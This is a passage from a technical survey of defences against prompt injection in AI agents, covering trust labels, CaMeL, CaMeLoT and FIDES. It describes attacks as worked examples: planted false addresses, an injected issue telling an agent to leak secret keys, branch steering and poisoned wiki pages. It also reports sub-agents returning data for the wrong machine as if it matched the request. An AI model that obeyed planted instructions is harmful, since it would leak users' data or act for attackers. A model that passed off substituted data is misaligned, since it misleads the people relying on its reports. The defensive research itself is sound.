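Other researchers want labels that record how much an input influenced an output. *GIF* (2026) slightly changes the numerical representation of a stretch of input and measures how far the model's output probabilities shift. A small shift means that little information flowed from that stretch. A policy could then require a check only when the influence is strong.

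*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) uses five levels, from input that doesn't reach the output to input that comes through intact. Each level has its own rule for passing on taint. The scheme also records whether the output is prose, structured data or something a computer can run, since the same planted text can do more harm in a shell command than in a paragraph.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists graded labels as one possible answer to label explosion and suggests two others. One is to remove or change an input and see how the agent's actions change. The other is to use the model's internals to work out a simpler algorithm that behaves the same way, then apply ordinary label rules to that algorithm.

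Any graded label still requires someone to decide how much influence is too much. The amount of information is also a poor guide to harm, since a single yes or no can determine whether the agent pays an invoice. *Sightline* argues that any method that leaves inputs out should report how often it misses a real flow. That would help developers compare methods, but a miss rate measured on ordinary text could badly understate the rate for text an attacker has designed to go unnoticed.

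### Who assigns the first labels

All of these methods need someone to label the sources first. Siddiqui and colleagues assume that these labels are correct and note that some already exist. Company mail servers mark messages from outside, and Google Workspace and Microsoft SharePoint let organisations classify documents. A tool's developer can also state in the tool's description how to label its results.

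In the design by Costa and colleagues, a tool attaches labels to its results as metadata. A label can cover a whole result or a single field, so a mail tool could label the body of an email differently from its date. Labelling by website is coarser. If one label covers a whole page on a trusted documentation site, a stranger's comment at the bottom is also labelled as trusted.

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier design with just two trust labels. The design treats outside information as untrusted unless a particular party vouches for it. It labels the output of its Gmail-sending tool as trusted because the tool returns only a confirmation. This is reasonable as long as that remains true, but if a later version quoted an invalid address in an error message, an attacker's text could enter the conversation with a trusted label.

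Users will probably complain about an overly strict label because it makes the agent refuse legitimate work, but an overly lenient one can go unnoticed. Suppose a company labels its internal wiki as trusted but lets outside contractors edit it. An instruction planted there wouldn't change the conversation's label, so the consequential calls it prompted would pass the trust rule, and the log would contain no violation. The method of Siddiqui and colleagues would make this worse, because it would keep the poisoned wiki page and discard harmless pages labelled untrusted.

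The default label marks user messages as trusted and public, and either part can be wrong. Text that a user pastes from a website would count as trusted. A password typed into a request would count as public, so the reader rule would let the agent send it anywhere. Costa and colleagues allow other labels for these messages, but someone has to notice when a message needs one.

Digital signatures can help establish where data came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or a code change from an authenticated maintainer, might justify a less restrictive label. But a signature proves who supplied the text, not that the text is safe or correct, so a policy must still specify what that supplier's text may influence.

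Siddiqui and colleagues propose giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label. This is the safe choice, but if an agent keeps one label for the whole conversation, a single unlabelled result would block every consequential call after it.

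## CaMeL: running a plan as code with checks on every value

An agent that keeps one label for its whole conversation loses most of its tools once it reads something untrusted. CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, labels each value instead. The privileged model writes its plan as a program, and because the program shows which values go into each step, ordinary code can work out the labels.

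Suppose Alice asks a CaMeL agent to prepare for her meeting. The agent could read Dan's untrusted email and still book a room, as long as the room and time came from Alice's request, because the email's label would restrict only the email and the values derived from it.

### From request to program

CaMeL handles a request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
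2. CaMeL's own interpreter, the software that runs this code, works through the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model like a function and states what type of answer it wants.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which allows or refuses the call.

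CaMeL uses Python because it is popular and language models write it well, according to a passage of the CaMeL paper that Willison quotes. The interpreter turns the program into a syntax tree of individual operations, then evaluates the tree piece by piece. A standard Python interpreter would compute the same values but wouldn't carry the tags along with them.

The planner can use only part of Python. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), it can't define its own functions or use recursion. The interpreter also rejects open-ended `while` loops. *PolicySniff* (2026), a study of how agents leak information through shared hardware, notes that the interpreter provides no clock. Without one, a program can't work out private data by timing its own steps.

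Real plans are still fairly long. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that 242 CaMeL plans for AgentDojo tasks averaged 52 lines of code, about five tool calls and nearly four branches. About half of the branches depended on a language model's answer.

The type of answer the program requests limits how an injection can alter the quarantined model's output. If the program requests an email address, an attacker can supply a false address but not a paragraph of instructions. A request for free text, such as a summary, has no such limit. Willison points out that this division of work also helps privacy, because the privileged model never receives tool results. A user could run the quarantined model on their own computer and keep the contents of their emails from the company that hosts the privileged model.

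The tags can differ between parts of the same tool result. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which describes an extension of CaMeL, gives the example of a calendar event. Its permitted readers are the user and the people invited. Its description may be trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted otherwise. The planner doesn't know in advance who wrote the description, so the interpreter can often determine whether to trust it only when it fetches the event.

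Policies are ordinary Python functions. Each one receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and returns a decision with a reason. Developers don't have to learn a special policy language, but someone still has to write a policy for each tool that can change something. The simulated tools in AgentDojo required 28 policies.

### Bob's address in three lines

Nikolaou and colleagues use a short program that closely matches the Bob example. Adapted to send an email, it looks like this:

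```
posts = read_channel("general")
address = ask_quarantined(f"Find Bob's address in {posts}", EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, body="Meeting at 3pm")
```

The second line inserts the posts into a question and asks for an answer of the type `EmailAddress`. Suppose that the developer treats the channel as untrusted, allows its members to read the posts, and treats the user's request as trusted and public. The interpreter then attaches these capabilities:

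| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `"general"` | The user's request | Anyone |
| `posts` | The channel | Members of the channel |
| `address` | The channel, by way of the quarantined model | Members of the channel |
| `"Meeting at 3pm"` | The user's request | Anyone |

The first line runs because reading the channel changes nothing. The second also runs, and `address` inherits the tags of the posts because the quarantined model derived it from them. Before running the third line, the interpreter checks the policy for sending email, which requires the recipient to come from a trusted source. The tags on `address` list the channel as a source, so the interpreter blocks the call. A policy that checked only who may read the note would have allowed the call, because anyone may read it.

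The trusted-recipient policy also blocks Bob's real address, as would any rule based on where an address came from. When a call breaks a policy, CaMeL can ask the user to confirm it so that the task can continue. Willison also describes a policy that permits known addresses without asking. If the user has saved Bob's address, this policy would allow it and stop an unfamiliar one, but an attacker could still substitute someone else's saved address.

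### Changing a password

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to check recent bank transactions and, if any look suspicious, change the account password to one given in the request. CaMeL's policy for the password-change tool allows the change only if the new password comes from a trusted source. Otherwise, it blocks the change and gives the reason that the password did not come from the user.

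Here the new password is in the user's request, so the policy allows the call. If the program had taken the password from a file or a payment message, the policy would have refused it. An attacker therefore can't choose the password and take over the account.

An attacker could still influence whether the password changes, for example by sending the user a payment that looks suspicious enough to trigger the change. This is branch steering, in which untrusted data determines which of the plan's existing paths the agent takes. It doesn't violate control-flow integrity, which requires only that the agent follow paths in a plan made from trusted input. Peters-Gill and colleagues say that CaMeL has this property when one agent works alone, but can lose it when several CaMeL agents pass work to each other.

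Branches can also leak private data. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a paper on the LLMbda calculus, describes a program that sends an email only if an account balance is above a certain amount. The message doesn't mention the balance, but the recipient learns something about it from the email's arrival. CaMeL's strict mode adds the tags of a condition to the steps that depend on it, so the email inherits the restrictions on the balance, though Garby and colleagues found leaks that get past this check. In the password task, however, strict mode would also add the tags on the untrusted transactions to the password call, and the policy could then refuse a change that the user had asked for.

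### What the plan does without policies

A developer can run CaMeL without any policies. The agent then keeps its control-flow integrity, but nothing checks the arguments, so it is as vulnerable to the false address as Willison's pattern is.

Garby and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 144 banking pairs by whether the plan alone could stop the attack. In 97, the attacker needs a tool call or file that the program for the user's task would never include. In the other 47, the program might already contain everything the attack needs, so the defence has to depend on checking the data.

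Two attacks from the first group still succeeded when Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planner responded with a loop that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools. Control-flow integrity gave little protection because the plan itself let whoever wrote the file choose the agent's actions, which a fixed plan is meant to prevent.

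Results for "CaMeL" can therefore describe different levels of protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their experiments without policies, partly because any set they chose would have been arbitrary. Developers may also be tempted to leave policies off so that CaMeL completes more tasks. In the reruns by Garby and colleagues, turning policies on roughly halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

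### Capabilities that describe and capabilities that permit

In a classical capability system, a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object, such as a file, and grants its holder certain rights over it. A program can't use the object without the token. In CaMeL, a capability describes a value but grants no rights over it. A policy decides what the agent may do with the value.

Some newer agent systems use tokens in the classical sense. In *L3M* (2026), tools reach files or the network only through functions that require a token, and a program can use only tokens its author already holds. The model receives only the tools its tokens cover, so a forbidden tool is "absent rather than refused".

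*AgentCap* (2026) uses signed tokens that specify which agent may take which action on which resource. Each token has an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. An agent can delegate its authority to another agent with a new token, which must cover the same action and resource and can't expire later or allow more calls than the original. Each delegation reduces the number of further delegations allowed.

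A general token for sending email would not protect the user in the Bob example, because it would permit an email to either address. A token restricted to Bob's real address would stop the attack, but its issuer would need to know the address in advance, and finding it is part of the task. CaMeL's tags handle this case better because they record where the address came from. Tokens suit limits that don't depend on the data better, such as barring an agent from the payroll system.

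The two kinds also fail differently. If a system loses a token, the agent can't act, but if it loses the tag that marks a value as untrusted, a policy may allow a call that it should refuse. Garby and colleagues report such a fault in CaMeL's interpreter, which treated untrusted values as trusted after a program inserted them into fixed text.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* describes TACIT, which checks capabilities before the code runs. The model writes programs in Scala, whose type checker verifies what effects each piece of code can have. Code that processes private data runs inside a wrapper where it can't print, write to a file or use the network. TACIT's planner can define functions and use recursion, and developers don't need to maintain a special interpreter. According to the paper, these checks complement policies enforced while the program runs.

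Garby and colleagues suggest a way to express both meanings in one system. A token can be a value with a trusted label, and a tool can require that value before it acts. Granting the agent permission then means giving it a value with that label.

### Documenting what tools return

An ordinary agent can call a tool without knowing much about the format of the result, because the model reads the result before deciding what to do next. CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a result it has never seen. If a channel tool returns messages with a field called `body` and the code tries to read `text`, the program fails.

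Tool descriptions often leave this information out. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the standard descriptions in AgentDojo and AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of tasks for cooperating agents, didn't specify return formats. They added full return formats for every tool, as the original CaMeL researchers had needed to do, and reported that CaMeL couldn't complete a reasonable share of tasks without them.

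A program can avoid some of the problem by giving a whole result to the quarantined model, which can extract an answer from almost any format. But this adds a model call, and the answer depends on everything in the result. If the planner has documentation showing where a field is, the program can read that field directly and keep its separate tags. For the calendar event, the program could then use a description the user wrote without inheriting the restrictions on text from other people.

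Peters-Gill and colleagues consider the extra documentation a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a company with a fixed set of its own tools, but less convincing for an agent that loads tools from outside servers, whose operators can change a format without warning.

When a program fails, CaMeL passes the error to the planner, which writes a new version. Garby and colleagues point out that an error can depend on untrusted data, yet each new attempt starts without taint. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this risk but gives no formal guarantee. Retrying can also repeat actions, for example if the first program sent an email before it failed.

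### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call just before it happens, so a refusal can come late in a task. In the Bob example, the agent has already read the channel and called the quarantined model before the policy refuses the email. Stopping a longer task halfway might leave changes that somebody has to undo.

CaMeLoT, released in September 2026 by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check between planning and running. It uses model checking, an established method for testing every path through a simplified model of a program. The process works like this:

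1. CaMeLoT divides the program into tool calls, assignments, branches and loops.
2. It gives each value one of four levels. In order of increasing restriction, these are trusted, user, untrusted and quarantined-model output. Text written into the program starts as trusted, and a combined value takes the most restricted level among its inputs.
3. It builds a finite-state model, in which each state is a point in the program and each transition is a possible next step. The model also records which tools have run and which arguments are tainted.
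4. A program called nuXmv tests the model against a set of rules.
5. If a path breaks a rule, nuXmv returns that path as a counterexample. CaMeLoT turns it into written feedback, and the privileged model revises the plan.
6. CaMeLoT repeats the check until a plan passes or the allowed number of repairs runs out. CaMeL then runs an accepted plan with its usual policies.

The rules are in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events as well as a single moment. The main forms are:

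| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AG *p* | On every path, *p* is true in every state |
| AF *p* | On every path, *p* eventually becomes true |
| A[*p* U *q*] | On every path, *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, and *q* does become true |

The rule for the Bob program is AG(call_send_email → recipient_trusted), which means that the recipient of every email the agent sends must be trusted. The model has five states: the start, one for each of the program's three lines, and the end. The third line sends an email to a tainted recipient, so nuXmv returns the path from the start to that line. CaMeLoT rejects the plan before the agent reads any posts.

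The check happens before any tool runs, so the feedback contains no untrusted tool results. Repairing the plan at this stage avoids the risk that CaMeL takes when it returns errors from a running program. But the planner can only repair some plans. It can add a missing approval step if a tool exists for requesting approval, but it can't make Bob's address trusted when the channel is the only place to find it.

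To keep its model finite, CaMeLoT ignores the conditions on branches and treats both directions as possible. After each pass through a loop, it allows for both another pass and an exit. This keeps it from missing a forbidden order of calls inside a loop, but it can reject a safe plan because of a path the program would never take. It also marks a value as tainted if its trustworthiness depends on something that only becomes known later, such as who wrote a calendar description.

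### How much of CaMeL the early check covers

Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies as temporal rules. For the trust conditions, they fully covered 22 policies, partly covered one and could not cover the other five. For the conditions about permitted readers, they covered 16 of 28, and only because the data was public. Reader lists often aren't available until a tool runs, so CaMeL still has to enforce the reader conditions.

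The researchers then ran both systems on all 97 AgentDojo user tasks, with plans from Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under either system. The other 75 came out as follows:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both allowed the plan | 42 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeL blocked it | 9 |
| Only CaMeLoT blocked it | 7 |

CaMeL and CaMeLoT agreed in 59 of the 75 cases. Most disagreements came from information that CaMeL had only while the program was running, such as who could read a file. Six of the seven plans that only CaMeLoT blocked were in the Workspace suite, where it could fully reproduce only one of CaMeL's 14 rules for tagging tool results. CaMeLoT treats uncertain values as tainted, which probably caused many of these blocks.

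This test included no attacks, so agreement between the two systems doesn't measure how well either one stops them. The 17 plans that both systems blocked were attempts to carry out legitimate requests. CaMeLoT's advantage on those tasks was that it refused before spending time and money on tool calls.

### Rules about order in a security team

A policy that checks one call at a time can't easily express a requirement about the whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues showed this with an agent for a security operations centre, the team that handles alerts about possible break-ins. They wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven variants, while a simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only taint caught one.

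| Rule | What the unsafe plan did | What a checker needs to know | Caught by simplified CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a computer is affected before isolating it | Isolated it first | Earlier calls | No |
| Get human approval before strong action | Isolated a computer without approval | Earlier calls | No |
| Isolate the computer at some point | Never isolated it | Later calls | No |
| Resolve or escalate every incident ticket | Left a ticket open | Later calls | No |
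| Don't isolate a computer immediately after scanning attachments | Did so | The previous call | No |
| Open a ticket before strong action | Acted without a ticket | Earlier calls | No |
| Don't block a network address from an untrusted source | Blocked one | The argument's source | Yes |

Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL's policies can naturally express, and they expected CaMeL to miss most of them. The score of seven to one therefore illustrates a difference in design, not how often real plans break such rules. It is also weak evidence about the benefit of checking in advance, because a system that kept a list of earlier calls could enforce four of the six missed rules while the agent was running. Other researchers have built systems that enforce rules about order in this way. The other two missed rules, which require isolating the computer and closing the ticket,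 depend on what happens later.

In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans itself. CaMeLoT caught all four bad plans, while the simplified CaMeL caught none. The bad plans came from unsafe user requests, such as one to skip approval because time was short. CaMeL's tags wouldn't flag these requests because they come from the user. A company could use temporal rules to limit what its own staff can get an agent to do, which is a different problem from prompt injection.

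CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request to check that a plan would do what the user asked. A language model selects from a fixed list of rule types, such as requiring one tool to run before another, and ordinary code translates the selection into temporal logic. For 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, the model identified exactly the state-changing tools that the correct solution used. For the other 12, a check based on the model's answer could test for the wrong actions. However, three of those 12 were marked wrong only because the model had correctly labelled an action as conditional, which the reference answer could not represent.

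## FIDES: hiding untrusted results and revealing them in restricted form

CaMeL's planner writes its whole program before any tool returns a result. The agent can take only the steps in that program, unless the program fails and the planner rewrites it. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers designed, uses the ordinary agent loop. The planner requests one tool call, receives some or all of the result, and then chooses the next call. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents across several requests, calls this an interleaved architecture because planning alternates with tool use.

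A FIDES planner can change its plan partway through a task. It can also see which fields a result contains before it writes a call that uses them, so it probably needs less documentation of return formats than CaMeL's planner. But the planner keeps going back to the conversation, so the program has to control what enters it. As Kolluri and colleagues describe, the agent can choose to read hidden text in full, but doing so taints the conversation and restricts its later actions.

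### The loop

FIDES combines a running label on the conversation with variables that stand for stored results. It works like this:

1. The program starts the conversation with the system message and the user's request, and by default labels both trusted and public.
2. The planner requests an ordinary tool call, puts a question to the quarantined model, or asks to inspect a variable.
3. Before an ordinary call, the program replaces any variable names with the stored values and checks the policy against the labels on the call and its arguments.
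4. If the call passes, the program runs it and labels the result.
5. The program shows the planner every part of the result that wouldn't make the conversation's label more restrictive. It stores the other parts in variables and shows only their names.
6. The planner chooses its next action, and the loop continues until it writes a final answer.

In the formal description of FIDES, a refused call ends the run, but in the version its designers tested, the planner receives a message that the policy blocked the call, and it can try something else.

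A call and its arguments can have different labels. The call takes the label of the conversation in which the planner wrote it, while an argument from a variable keeps the label of the stored data. If `#summary` holds untrusted data and the planner writes a call to email it to Bob without having read anything untrusted, the call is trusted but the email body is untrusted.

### Hiding only what would change the label

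Plain variable passing hides every tool result from the planner, even a harmless confirmation that an email was sent. FIDES shows the planner a result if the result's label may flow to the conversation's label, and hides it otherwise. It applies this test separately to each item in a list and each field in a record.

Suppose the agent searches an inbox while the conversation is still trusted. The mail server sets the date of each email, so a developer could label the dates trusted. The sender writes the subject and body, so the developer labels those untrusted. The planner sees the real dates, but in place of each subject and body it sees a name such as `#read_emails_0.subject` or `#read_emails_0.body`. It can find the latest email and forward its body without reading anything the sender wrote. FIDES's designers suggest that a mail server could also authenticate the sender's address, although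 an attacker can still choose the wording of an address they own.

Once the planner has read something untrusted, the program no longer hides other data solely for being untrusted, because the conversation is already untrusted.

The algorithm treats confidentiality the same way, so it would hide a trusted but private file from a conversation that was still public. In their experiments, however, the designers hid only untrusted data and relied on the policy checks to protect private data.

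All of this depends on how fields are labelled. For the experiments, the designers labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. This gave a clear baseline, but it made the test easier than real use, where nobody knows in advance which fields attackers will write in.

In the password task, the agent should change the password only if a recent transaction looks suspicious. The planner could see amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, but the subject of the untrusted transaction was hidden in a variable. In some runs, GPT-4o judged a transaction suspicious because it was large, then changed the password without reading the subject. The conversation stayed trusted, so the policy allowed the change, even though whoever sends the user money chooses the amount.

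### Tasks sorted by what the planner has to see

In FIDES, a task is data-independent if the planner can work out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, though the values passed between the calls can still vary. In a data-dependent task, the sequence depends on what the tools return, so the planner has to observe some of that data.

The designers also separate data-independent tasks that only move data around from those that need a language model to process it. They sorted all 97 AgentDojo user tasks this way, and their percentages work out at the counts in the last column:

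| Class | Example | Planner that can complete it safely | AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent | Send my three latest emails to a colleague on Slack | Variable passing | 26 |
| Data-independent with a query | Summarise my three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague | Variable passing with a quarantined model | 51 |
| Data-dependent | Check my three latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to my calendar | FIDES with restricted answers | 20 |

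"Safely" here means that the model generated each consequential call from trusted input, though the data-dependent case allows some use of restricted answers. An ordinary agent can complete all three examples, but it reads the emails before it sends a message or creates an event, so none of those calls meets the condition.

Of the 20 data-dependent tasks, 16 are in Banking and Slack, and only two are in Workspace, the largest suite. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

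Variable passing can't complete the meeting task, even with a quarantined model. The quarantined model can determine whether an email contains a meeting request, but the program puts its answer in a variable too. The planner can refer to that variable but can't read whether the answer is yes or no, so it can't decide whether to create an event.

### Inspecting a variable or asking about it

A FIDES planner can inspect a variable, which adds its full contents to the conversation and joins their label to the conversation's label. If the contents are untrusted, the planner is exposed to any instructions in them, and the trust rule then blocks its consequential calls.

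The planner can reveal much less by asking the quarantined model a question and specifying the type of answer. The program enforces the type with constrained decoding, so the quarantined model can't produce anything else. The answer goes into a new variable, which the planner can inspect. The meeting task then runs as follows:

1. The planner requests the three emails, and the program stores their text in variables.
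2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and requires a yes or no.
3. The planner inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks for the event details in a fixed structure. These stay in a variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable.

The planner reads one word that depends on the emails. An attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can change that word but can't add a sentence to it. They can also change the event details, because the user asked the agent to take them from the emails.

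### Yes or no, one of eight, or free text

The most that a single answer can convey is log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the number of possible answers. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities:

| Type of answer | Possible answers | Most it can convey | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | Pick one of two outcomes |
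| One of eight options | 8 | 3 bits | Pick one of eight outcomes |
| A ten-digit number | 10 billion | About 33 bits | Supply an account or phone number |
| 100 lowercase letters and spaces | 27¹⁰⁰ | About 475 bits | Write a short instruction |
| Free text of any length | Unlimited | Unlimited | Write detailed instructions or copy out a document |

With eight options, an attacker can influence which one is returned but not its wording, because the planner writes the list. This holds only if the planner takes the options from trusted text, since an attacker could put an instruction among options copied from an untrusted web page.

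FIDES records the type of an answer in its label. The types form a lattice, in which yes or no ranks below a choice from a longer list, and a choice from a list ranks below free text. A full label has a security part and a type part, and the system joins each part separately. If an email is public but untrusted, a yes-or-no answer drawn from it has the label ((untrusted, public), yes/no), and a summary of it has the label ((untrusted, public), free text).

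A policy can then accept the yes-or-no answer for a particular tool and reject the summary, even though both come from the same email. Accepting the answer is a form of endorsement, which means deliberately treating an untrusted value as trusted for a stated purpose. The same mechanism can declassify private data, for instance by letting an outsider learn whether someone is free on Friday without seeing the rest of their calendar.

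In one sample run, the user asked the agent to reserve a Paris hotel if its rating was above 4. The program hid the reviews, the quarantined model compared the rating with 4, and the planner inspected the answer, "true", before making the reservation. The designers' policy for hotel bookings requires a trusted call. With an ordinary label, reading the answer would make the conversation untrusted and block the booking. A policy that took the answer's type into account could allow it.

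The type part of the label doesn't record how many answers the planner has read. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so a conversation with twenty yes-or-no answers can have the same label as a conversation with one. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million cases, and ten well-chosen questions can identify one secret value among 1,024. A developer who relies on types to limit an attacker's influence would also need to limit the number of questions.

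### Small answers that decide large actions

A short answer can still have serious consequences. In another FIDES example, the quarantined model reads some emails and chooses whether to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward an email. The choice conveys less than two bits, but an attacker who gets the model to choose forwarding has influenced what the agent sends out. In the hotel task, a false rating could make the user pay for a room they wouldn't have wanted.

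The designers reply that low-capacity answers are less useful for delivering an injection or leaking data, and that a yes or no is unlikely to lead to an injection attack on its own. They also leave the decision to the policy, so a developer could accept a yes-or-no answer before creating a calendar entry but refuse it before making a bank transfer.

This works well against hijacking, because an attacker limited to one bit can't give the planner a new goal or a new recipient. It works less well against branch steering, where the attacker only wants one of the outcomes the planner already allows. A developer therefore has to consider how bad the worst outcome is, as well as how many outcomes there are.

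Garby and colleagues also object that when FIDES lets a constrained answer through, a reviewer of that run can't tell whether it was the harmless exception the developer intended or a real leak. Their own language, LLMbda, makes each endorsement an explicit step in the program, where a reviewer can find it. They also point out that FIDES's own evaluation didn't allow constrained answers, which its designers had judged unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The benchmark scores therefore don't show how safe or useful such answers are.

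### The policies as conditions on labels

Kolluri and colleagues write the policies as upper limits on labels. A policy sets a limit π_f for the call and a limit π_i for each argument. If the call has label ℓ and argument *i* has label ℓ_i, the policy permits the call when ℓ → π_f and ℓ_i → π_i for every argument. As in Denning's notation, the arrow means "may flow to". The trust rule and the reader rule then become two conditions, in which ⊤ means that there is no limit on that part of the label:

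| Policy | Condition |
|---|---|
| Trusted action (the trust rule) | π_f = (trusted, ⊤), with the same limit for each argument that must be trusted |
| Permitted flow (the reader rule) | π_d = (⊤, R), where *d* is the data sent and R is its set of recipients |

A tool that sends data out can require either condition or both. FIDES covered 27 AgentDojo tools with three general policies, whereas CaMeL used 28 individual ones. Twenty-one of the tools, including those for payments, password changes and deletions, required a trusted call. Calls to five others, such as those for sending emails and Slack messages, had to meet only one of the two conditions. Adding people to a calendar event required both.

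General policies save work and leave fewer places to make a mistake. *SPA* notes that systems with richer metadata can express constraints that simple label comparisons can't, but their guarantees depend on someone writing every tool's policy correctly and completely.

When the three policies in the FIDES experiments check for a trusted action, however, they check only the label on the call, not the labels on its arguments. They therefore wouldn't stop a call that used the false address for Bob, because the planner's call would be trusted even though the address wasn't.

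FIDES can enforce a stricter policy for messages, which requires the call and the recipient to be trusted but allows an untrusted body. Like CaMeL's policy, it would block a message to the false address, and also one to Bob's real address if that address came from the channel.

### Forwarding a summary of two emails

Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise two emails and forward the summary to a colleague. Bob sent one of the emails to Alice and Carol. Dan, an outsider, sent the other to Alice and Bob. FIDES's designers infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, which gives these labels:

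| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's email | Untrusted | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| Dan's email | Untrusted | Alice, Bob, Dan |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Alice, Bob |

The agent can produce the summary in two ways. If the quarantined model writes it, the planner sees only a variable name, and its call to send the email is trusted. If the planner inspects the emails and writes the summary itself, the call takes the same label as the summary. With the recipient's address taken from Alice's request, and only the call's label counting towards the trusted-action check, the results are:

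| Who writes the summary | Recipient | Trusted action | Permitted flow | If either is enough | If both are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined model | Bob | Passes | Passes | Sent | Sent |
| Quarantined model | Carol | Passes | Fails | Sent | Refused |
| Planner | Bob | Fails | Passes | Sent | Refused |
| Planner | Carol | Fails | Fails | Refused | Refused |

Carol never received Dan's email, so sending her the summary gives her new information. When the quarantined model writes the summary, the "either" policy still allows sending it because Alice asked for it and no untrusted text influenced the planner's decision. Security researchers call this robust declassification because an attacker can't trigger the release.

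When the planner writes the summary, the "either" policy still lets it go to Bob, who could already read both originals. If an instruction planted in Dan's email led the agent to try sending the summary to Dan instead, neither check would pass.

Neither policy ensures that the summary is accurate. Dan's email could cause the quarantined model to leave something out or return an empty summary, and the email to Bob would still pass. The FIDES version of the reader check also rejects messages that contain an untrusted link, since a link can carry private data to an attacker's website. But the "either" policy allows a trusted call even if it fails the reader check, so a planted link in the quarantined model's summary could still reach Bob.

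Microsoft has published a similar policy for messages in Teams, its workplace chat service. The policy allows a message if the agent wrote the call in a trusted context. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's current members and allows the message if all of them may read the content. If some may not, it prompts the user with a list of the people who would gain access.

### The version in Agent Framework

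FIDES became an experimental feature of Agent Framework in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). By default, this version hides every untrusted result and sends any question about it to the quarantined model. It also labels that model's answers as untrusted. Microsoft lists constrained decoding as a future direction for its prototypes, so typed answers are still mainly a research idea.

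Developers can turn hiding off and rely on the policy checks. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker plants an instruction in a public report to read a file of secret keys and post the contents as a comment. With hiding off, the planner reads the instruction and may follow it. The framework lets the planner open the file, but the conversation then counts as private, so the framework blocks the public comment or asks a person to approve it. This can stop the leak even if the planner is completely fooled.

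That protection depends on the developer labelling each tool's results. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public, the opposite of the restrictive default that Siddiqui and colleagues recommend. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

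## Tasks whose next step depends on untrusted content

A FIDES planner can choose its next step based on a yes or no from a stranger's email, because it has already planned a step for each answer. This isn't possible for some ordinary requests, such as doing everything on a to-do list, because no planner can write the steps without reading the list.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for injection defences, sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content:

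| Type | Example | What the planner knows before reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | Change my address to the one in this request | The action and all its arguments |
| Parameter-open | Pay the bill in this file | The action, but not the amount or the payee |
| Action-open | Do all the tasks on my to-do list at this web address | Neither the actions nor their arguments |

The defences it tested worked less well on more open-ended requests. A fixed plan can pay a bill by passing the amount and payee as variables, but anyone who can alter the bill can then change both. If the request is to do the tasks on a to-do list, the planner can only give up or write a program that carries out whatever is on the list. CaMeL's planner wrote such a program in the banking task where attacks succeeded when CaMeL ran without its security policies.

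Tasks whose next step depends on untrusted content are rare in the standard benchmarks. *AgentDyn* counts only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing the agent to replan while it works. The FIDES paper counts 20 as data-dependent, probably because its category includes tasks where a planner could write every branch in advance.

### Steps that the plan lacks

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when CaMeL agents failed at legitimate tasks, it was mostly because they had committed to a plan before seeing any data. Some tasks required an extra action that the agent could discover only from a tool's result. CaMeL's planner can rewrite a program that stops with an error, but a program that omits a necessary step can still finish without one.

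They also found a less visible failure in AssetOpsBench, which they call unchecked scope substitution. In this benchmark, a main agent delegates questions about industrial equipment to specialised sub-agents. When a sub-agent couldn't get data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a different machine or period. The main agent's program, written before the reply arrived, could continue as if the data matched the request.

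A planner can write checks into its program. In one published run, the program tries again if a sub-agent's reply begins with an error message. But substituted data looks like a normal answer, so to catch it the planner would also have to write checks for the machine and dates. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't say how often each failure occurred.

Harmless changes in the outside world can also make a fixed plan fail. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that keeps repeating a failing call and never completes its task. The paper argues that plans with branches only partly solve this problem and that agents need secure ways to replan.

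### Planning for an unseen screen

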